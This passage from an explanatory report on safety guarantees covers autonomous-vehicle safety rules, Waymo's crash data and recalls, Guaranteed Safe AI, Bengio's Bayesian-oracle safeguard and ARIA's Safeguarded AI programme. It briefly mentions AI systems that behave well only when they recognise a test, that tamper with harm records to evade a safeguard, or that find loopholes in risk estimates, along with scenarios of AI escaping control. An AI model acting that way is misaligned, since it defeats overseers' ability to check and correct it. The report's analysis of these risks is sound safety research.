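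Proving properties of closed loops is now a separate field. Sasaki (2026) reports on an annual competition for systems that contain neural networks, and contrasts it with VNN-COMP, which mostly checks networks in isolation. Some VNN-COMP problems do include the surrounding system. One requires a proof that a small drone controlled by a network is stable. To make this easier, the problem's designers replaced the drone's equations with another small network trained to imitate them. A successful proof holds for the imitation. To apply it to a real drone, engineers would also need bounds on the errors of both the imitation and the equations.

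The safety of a real aircraft also depends on its sensors, its response to commands and the behaviour of other pilots. The evidence for ACAS X on these points comes from radar records, encounter models and flight tests. In 2012 the FAA was planning a first flight test in prearranged encounters with other aircraft. Such a test can show whether the equipment works and whether pilots accept the advice, but it has far too few encounters to measure a collision rate.

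A network can satisfy its proved property and still contribute to a collision. If faulty sensors report an intruder near and approaching from the left when it is on the right, the correct output is "strong right", which turns the aircraft towards the intruder.

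## Driverless cars: a written safety rule and evidence from miles driven

Cars follow one another a few tens of metres apart, and no advisory system coordinates their drivers. Some developers of driverless cars have written down a rule for careful driving and proved that a car obeying it will not cause a collision. Others rely mainly on comparing their cars' crash rate with that of human drivers.

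### A rule for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best-known written rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas for five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

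For the first of these, the formula gives the shortest safe gap to the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and accelerates at a in the meantime, which accounts for the first two terms. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at b_min. The last is the front car's stopping distance.

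Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response takes 1 second, a is 3 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21.5 metres before it brakes and reaches 23 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 63 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe gap falls to about 41 metres.

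Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. The rear car must start braking within the time ρ, at b_min or more, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap was safe just before the danger began, and the formula leaves enough room for this response, so the rear car does not hit the front one. The same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. When several cars are nearby, the rear car calculates the limit on its acceleration for each one and obeys the strictest.

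*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a successor to the program that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. The paper also converts the proved model into Python code, with monitors that report when a simulated car departs from the model.

### What the proof assumes about drivers and roads

The uncertainty set contains every front car that brakes at b_max or less and does not reverse. The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and a rear car that kept the 63-metre gap can hit it at about 6 metres per second. A higher b_max protects against this but makes driving more defensive. In the extreme, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 88 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose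 these numbers, because the numbers determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

The rear car's braking is also uncertain. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the formula, in a project funded by Intel, Weast's employer. Braking depends on the grip between tyres and road, and gravity works against it on a descent. On a downhill slope of 1 in 10, both cars in the example lose about 1 m/s² of braking, and the safe gap grows from 63 to 81 metres. Cornering also reduces the braking available, because turning the car uses part of the tyres' grip. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total and the car is cornering at 6 m/s², only about 5.3 m/s² is left for braking.

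Ice has a far larger effect. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second when the front car can brake at up to 1 g. A following car that can brake at 0.6 g needs about 40 metres, but one on ice that can brake at only 0.05 g needs 695 metres. No one would accept cars that kept that gap on a dry summer day, so a designer cannot assume the worst road everywhere.

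Koopman and colleagues also found a case outside the original proof, which assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. If the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of 4.6 metres, but the cars collide unless the gap is at least 9.6 metres. They added a second formula for this case.

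The original paper allowed for different braking values on wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues extended this by dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry flat road or icy hill. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within each region, and the car uses weather reports, maps and its own measurements to determine which region it is in. It might switch to the icy region before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice.

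This makes the rule practical, but it moves the uncertainty into the choice of region. A car that mistakes ice for dry road keeps a distance of 40 metres when it needs 695, and the proof for dry road does not apply. Koopman and colleagues accept that the choice of region is a matter of probability. They prefer this to putting probabilities into the distance formula itself, which would lose the benefit of a proof.

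### What the proof assumes about sensors

The formula also needs the distance to the car ahead and both cars' speeds. If the sensors miss a car, the rule doesn't limit how fast the driverless car can approach it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. They aim for no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to check the sensing.

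This small amount of data can be enough if the subsystems' errors are independent. If two subsystems each make a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, and their errors are unrelated, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But errors can have a common cause, as they did in the two inertial units on Ariane 5. Heavy fog, for example, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, lists later extensions, including one for uncertain perception.

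### The rule of three

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a written rule partly because counting crashes takes so long. Suppose a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile. Its probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−p·n).

If fatal crashes occur at a rate of p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is 5 per cent when p·n = ln 20, or about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

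Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied it to the human death rate in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is no worse takes

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, worked out that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years for this, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

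Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. A count of random events typically varies by about its square root, so an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent needs about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release.

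Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car meets their own target. Even this is too low, because a car that narrowly misses the target would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. The rule of three gives 90 billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing a single line of the planning software means starting again, since nobody can be sure that the change is harmless.

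Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator accurate for one version of the software may be inaccurate for the next. A new version might very occasionally make a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers do not react as real ones would, the simulator can fail to reproduce the resulting crashes, even if it predicted the old version's crash rate perfectly.

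### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven nearly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock asked for. Its safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human benchmark is exact.

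| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo calculates the benchmark from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city.

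Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo must report every injury crash to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. That is a national estimate, and the intervals do not include its uncertainty. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The airbag figures are uncorrected and still show an 82 per cent reduction, so under-reporting can explain only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

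The percentages also depend on the human crash rate in each city. Waymo's cars have slightly fewer injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix (0.56) than in San Francisco (0.67). But the reduction relative to human drivers is smaller in Phoenix (71 per cent) than in San Francisco (90 per cent), because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

The benchmark is the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, distracted or in old cars. Waymo says it cannot compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers in the same way because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all drivers and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of newer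 cars.

Waymo's own researchers did most of this work, though other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

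The reduction is largest at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes and Waymo had 15. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and its results are consistent with this. The benchmark predicts 169 rear-end crashes, and Waymo had 88, almost half of its total. Those 88 include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. A rule such as RSS governs only the rear car, so a driverless car in front could comply perfectly and still be hit.

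### Deaths and new software

These data provide much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that Waymo's cars are no worse than human drivers. With one death, the 95 per cent upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human average. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison and does not publish a separate figure for deaths.

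The reduction in serious crashes is indirect evidence about deaths, since many of the same things cause serious injuries and deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations covered only crashes that people caused. A driverless car might also cause fatal crashes of a kind that people rarely cause.

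The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes for each version. Waymo reported a pooled figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure after 220 million. The most recent 100 million miles must therefore have had a similar reduction, so the average does not just reflect good earlier results.

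Evidence from miles driven still cannot establish that the next version is safe. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and, at the present rate, have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If a new version doubled that rate, there would be about 22, and engineers could usually distinguish the increase from chance. Detecting a doubling in crashes with serious injuries or deaths with the same reliability would take nearly five years. Waymo therefore uses separate tests and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) to decide whether to release a version. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process is working.

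### Closed lanes and the California ban

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them. Applying the 82 per cent figure to freeways is a prediction under distribution shift. The cars' behaviour on freeways led to restrictions in 2026.

In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In the autumn, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three Waymo cars again drove into closed construction zones, on separate occasions, near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

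On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country, for the second time that year. The pause affected San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It did not affect driving on city streets.

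Waymo filed two more recalls the following week. One was for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. The other was for cars that fail to stay stopped at intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo had installed an update for the hand signals but was still working on one for closed lanes.

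Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, so these incidents would not have affected a crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways. A real danger can also have little effect on an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a closure, and a driverless car there is 100 times as likely to injure someone as a human driver. The overall reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent, although road workers would face most of the added risk.

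The following-distance rule would not have kept the cars out of the closed lanes either. A closed lane is often empty, so a car can enter it with a safe gap to the nearest vehicle ahead. To apply any rule about closures, the car must recognise cones, barriers and signs that vary from site to site. RSS can limit the harm once the car has detected a worker or a parked lorry, but it does not detect that the lane is closed.

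Waymo can correct such faults with new software, but it then needs evidence that the correction works. In December 2025 it issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. No collisions resulted. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining that recall on 6 November 2026 and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

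## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British Safeguarded AI programme

A rule for following distance covers one hazard for one kind of machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the method behind such rules to AI systems of every kind, including those more capable than people. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. David Dalrymple also led a £59 million programme with similar aims at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

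### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety for dangerous AI systems. Testers may miss a failure, and a deceptive system may behave well only because it recognises the test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Guaranteed Safe AI is intended to provide a quantitative safety guarantee using three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model or gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

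This approach does not require anyone to understand the AI itself. The AI can be a large neural network whose outputs must be approved before use, much as a safety filter checks a learning controller's actions. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the two programs to behave identically and the Rust version to be free of certain security flaws. The world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

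In another example, an AI decides whether a laboratory may synthesise a requested DNA sequence. The world model has to describe how molecular structures cause disease. Engineers can write down the model for the translation task, but nobody knows enough biology to write this one.

The specification can be just as difficult. A chatbot should not give harmful advice, but people disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about them. Developers could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but an AI that searches hard for ways to satisfy the measure may find advice that satisfies it and is still harmful.

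### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked, regardless of how hard it is to build.

| Level | World model | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing explicit; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its accuracy on data |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities | Whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made, such as those in scientific papers |
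| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly made with the help of machine learning | A full audit by human experts |
| 4 | Simplified models of real phenomena | A proof that they are consistent with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof about the AI system alone |

Reluplex's proofs about the ACAS Xu networks illustrate Level 5 because the proofs hold regardless of how aircraft fly. For the same reason, they cannot establish that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

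Level 4 requires a sound abstraction, a simplified model that allows for everything the detailed system can do. For example, a model in which the air may push a drone with any force up to 3 newtons is sound if larger forces are physically impossible in the conditions of use. The model is still sound if it also allows motions that never occur, though this makes it more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, just as scientists model a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation required.

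"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that engineers can write an adequate model by hand when the surroundings are known or controllable, and gives aircraft controllers and self-driving cars as examples. It places hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Nobody derived the pilots' responses in ACAS X from physics, and Jeannin and colleagues' proofs assume that neither aircraft turns. Level 3, where experts vouch for the assumptions, fits better.

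A hand-written world model may be too inaccurate for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that machine learning or some other automatic method must produce the model in these cases. One option is to have language models write it as a human-readable program that attaches probabilities to its predictions. This could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program.

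People are especially hard to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a human-level AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that it could also be easy to interpret. They suggest instead listing the things each person might do and checking that the specification holds for all of them. RSS treats the driver in front this way. But if a chatbot's users might do anything with its answers, a verifier could approve very few of them.

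One system can combine several levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of society. Any guarantee that relies on both is no more reliable than the looser model.

### How model errors add up

The world model doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a verifier proves that an AI will meet its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the AI will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

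(1 − ε)ⁿ,

because the proof applies for as long as the model has been right at every step. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A flawless proof based on a model that is right 99.99 per cent of the time guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety over 10,000 steps. Raising that guarantee to 99.9 per cent requires an error rate per step, ε, of about one in ten million. The real chance of safety may be much higher than the guarantee, since many errors in a model are harmless.

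The formula also requires ε to be the probability of an error given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, the errors could be spread so that each run contains exactly one, and the guarantee in the example would be zero.

Engineers could try to measure ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. By the rule of three, they would need 30 million steps without an error to be 95 per cent confident that ε is below one in ten million. At one step per second, that would take almost a year.

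The measured steps must also resemble the ones that the guarantee covers. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that distribution shift will happen. An AI that searches for the best plan creates a further problem, which an error rate measured on ordinary plans would not reveal. Suppose the AI can choose from a million plans and the model is wrong about 100 of them. A plan picked at random has a 0.01 per cent chance of being one of the 100. But if the model's errors make some of those 100 look better than every other plan, the AI will choose one of them every time.

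Monitoring can make a larger ε acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup controller if any appear. If this prevented harm from 99 per cent of model errors, the effective ε in the example would fall to one in a million, and the guarantee would rise from 37 to 99 per cent.

They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before each renewal. In the example, the guarantee for a period of 100 steps is 99 per cent, but over 100 such periods it falls back to 37 per cent. Renewals therefore reduce the overall risk only if developers improve the model or catch its errors between renewals.

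### Learning many theories at once

Bengio's approach to uncertainty about the world model is to learn many possible models and rely on the pessimistic ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of the models is correct, but that nobody knows which. If a system blocks an action whenever any model predicts too much risk, it never underestimates the danger, because the correct model is one of those it checks.

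A committee like this would block almost everything, so the method gives vetoes only to plausible theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates as data arrive, and the system ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory has a veto if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

Suppose three theories were equally likely at first, and the data have since changed their probabilities to these:

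| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk of harm from an action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 50% |

The system blocks actions with a risk above 2 per cent. The probability-weighted average risk is about 1.2 per cent, so a system that relied on the average would allow this action. With α = 0.05, only A and B can block the action, and the system still allows it. With α = 0.01, C can too, and the system blocks it.

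Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ·P*,

where P* is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never loses its veto. The highest risk predicted by any theory with a veto is then an upper limit on the true risk. In the example P* is one third, so a guarantee with 95 per cent probability needs α below about 0.017. The setting of 0.01 qualifies and 0.05 does not. The proof doesn't require independent data, so it also covers an AI whose actions affect what it observes next.

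The guarantee requires more caution as the number of theories grows. If the truth is one of a million equally likely theories, α has to be below one in 20 million. A theory with a probability of only one in ten million could then block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions and receives a random reward, but the game explodes if the reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of how the rewards work, so a 95 per cent guarantee needed α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the game rarely exploded but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the game exploded often. At intermediate values, the safeguard did about as well as one based on the average risk, which has no such guarantee.

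The researchers had included the true theory among the 1,024. The theorem requires the list to contain a correct theory, but outside a game nobody can be sure that it does. If the truth is missing and the data are independent, the probabilities settle on the theories closest to it. Those may still be dangerously wrong outside the data, as the straight line fitted to a spring was. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for limits that need only partial explanations, so that no single theory has to be right about everything.

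Their method could also learn the wrong idea of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. If the AI tampers with the records, the new data will favour the theory about records, and the correct theory may lose its veto. But if α is small enough, both theories very probably have vetoes before the tampering starts. The system can therefore avoid the first act of tampering, provided that the correct theory counts it as harm.

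Exact calculations with this many theories are usually impractical, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate the probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover that network's errors. The researchers list this as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimates. The world models in robots' learned safety filters have the same weakness.

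Bengio's larger proposal, Scientist AI, is a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. It could act as a safeguard for a separate AI agent. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the theorem, adds that someone could still turn such a system into an agent by adding software, regardless of any result about how developers train it.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

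Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that an AI is safe, presumably nobody can ensure its safety any other way.

The Ariane 5 failure supports stating assumptions explicitly in models that people can read, because reviewers could not easily find the assumption that failed. A trained simulator's assumptions are spread across its weights, so it may be no easier to examine than the AI it is meant to check. Explicit assumptions can also be false, and real-world tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a model, such as those Waymo's cars had at closed freeway lanes.

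Their other reply is that in many of the most worrying scenarios where AI escapes human control, it reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require an accurate understanding of the world. If AI can be that dangerous, they argue, an accurate enough world model must be possible.

This shows at most that the AI could have such a model, whereas a verifier needs one that people can inspect and trust. The verifier's task is also harder, because it must be right about every output it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way.

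The record of formal verification is another reason for doubt. It has succeeded mainly with software and computer chips, which people design to follow exact rules. For example, engineers formally checked the design of a computer that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered the computer's logic, but not the Martian atmosphere or the possibility of a defective transistor.

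Biology is much harder to describe exactly. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes, and the cell had only the genes it needed to survive. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state, and in 2024 a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

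Some of the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want don't require anything like this. They suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials. Engineers can also design a machine to be easy to verify, instead of trying to prove something about an existing one.

These guarantees are achievable because they are narrower. A DNA synthesiser can be proven to refuse every sequence on a list, but the list will not include a new pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues' fuller DNA example limits the risk of any harmful use, which again requires a model of disease.

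Similarly, engineers need only a program, the rules of its language and assumptions about the computer to prove that the program behaves as specified. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's server would require a model of every server it might contact.

A sound proof about a design does not show that the machine matches it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They propose extending the proofs down to sensors, memory and processors, with protection against tampering, though someone would still have to inspect the finished machines.

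Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want several approaches, and they expect partial successes, such as verified sensors, to be useful even if their most ambitious plans fail. The two sides disagree about whether guarantees can cover dangers that involve human behaviour or biology. The proposal has no working example in these areas yet.

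Better AI will help more with proofs than with world models. A small, trusted program can check every step of a proof that an AI has found, but no such program can check whether a world model is accurate, because that requires evidence from the world.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts. The first developed tools for writing world models and checking proofs, the second was to develop the machine learning, and the third would apply both to real problems. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding for applications.

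In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, in which it had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the AI abilities that the gatekeeper needed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He said that many of the abilities would probably arrive soon without ARIA's help, and that it was more likely than not that none of the applicants would win the money. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

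ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems. It had wanted to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper with safety guarantees instead of a general chat interface. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but the pace of progress has since proved this false. The first round of projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

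Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives another reason for the programme's change of aim: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large groups of AI agents produce software and other designs, along with proofs that these are correct.

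Its first focus is cybersecurity, partly because AI is making attackers more capable. There is also evidence that the method works there. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Formal proofs have taken far more effort to write for large systems than for small ones, and Ammann expects AI to change that. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and software projects give feedback faster than physical ones.

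His leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attack. These systems once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet.

ARIA said it changed course because of the speed of AI progress, and did not cite the difficulty of modelling the world. But the change also moves the programme towards problems with better hand-specified models. The rules of a programming language or a network protocol are already written down, so a team verifying a firewall doesn't have to predict an economy or a disease. The team still has to make assumptions about what attackers can do, and its proof doesn't cover attacks outside those assumptions.

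ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), has one track for teams that build and verify software in eight-week cycles and another for a team that attacks each verified system. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. It has not yet announced any technical results from these projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further round, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, that offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

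World models remain part of the programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on languages for describing them, and some of this work has finished. The languages should be able to combine software, physical processes, random events and neural networks in one model. Ammann also wants them to represent uncertainty that cannot be expressed as a probability, such as a range that a designer gives for a number.

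The tools will also support neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a property and is much easier to check than to find. The quantity V in the stability proof for adaptive control is an example, because anyone with the formula can verify that V never increases. For a complicated system, a neural network could search for a suitable V and a small program could check it. The result would still depend on the model of the system, as the stability proof did in the Rohrs counterexample.

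Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for AI to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. People can rely on this help only as far as the AI is trustworthy, which Ammann lists as an open question. A proof checker will reject an unreliable AI's invalid proofs, but it won't detect errors in the specification.

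## Whether large language models have anything like known dynamics

A verified firewall can limit what an AI system reaches, regardless of what happens inside it. A guarantee about the system's own behaviour needs a model of that behaviour, as Newton's laws provide for a drone. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, get almost all their behaviour from data, but their developers know some things about them more exactly than any engineer knows a drone.

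### Every weight but no summary

Developers choose the architecture, the training data, the objective and the rule that changes the weights. The simplest version of that rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L(θ(t)),

where θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the network does on the data) and η is the learning rate. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call these the "equations of motion" of training. Engineers can record every weight and every intermediate value. What stands in the way of a theory, they argue, is complexity, because nothing is hidden.

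Anyone with the weights of a trained language model can calculate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one) after any given text. Apart from rounding, this calculation has no model mismatch.

Developers lack a short description from which they could derive a language model's behaviour. In the one-number example at the start of the report, the factor a − k determined what would happen to every possible deviation. Engineers generally have to run a language model on a text to find out how it responds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens, so they cannot test them all.

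Four lines of research might supply a description: scaling laws, the theory of training, control theory and reverse engineering.

### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the regularity that developers rely on: loss falls as a power law when they increase model size, data or computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

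L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E, A, B, α and β to the results of training runs, and nobody derived them from the architecture.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula to them. The predictions in the last two rows come from the two sets of coefficients.

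| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times as many of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

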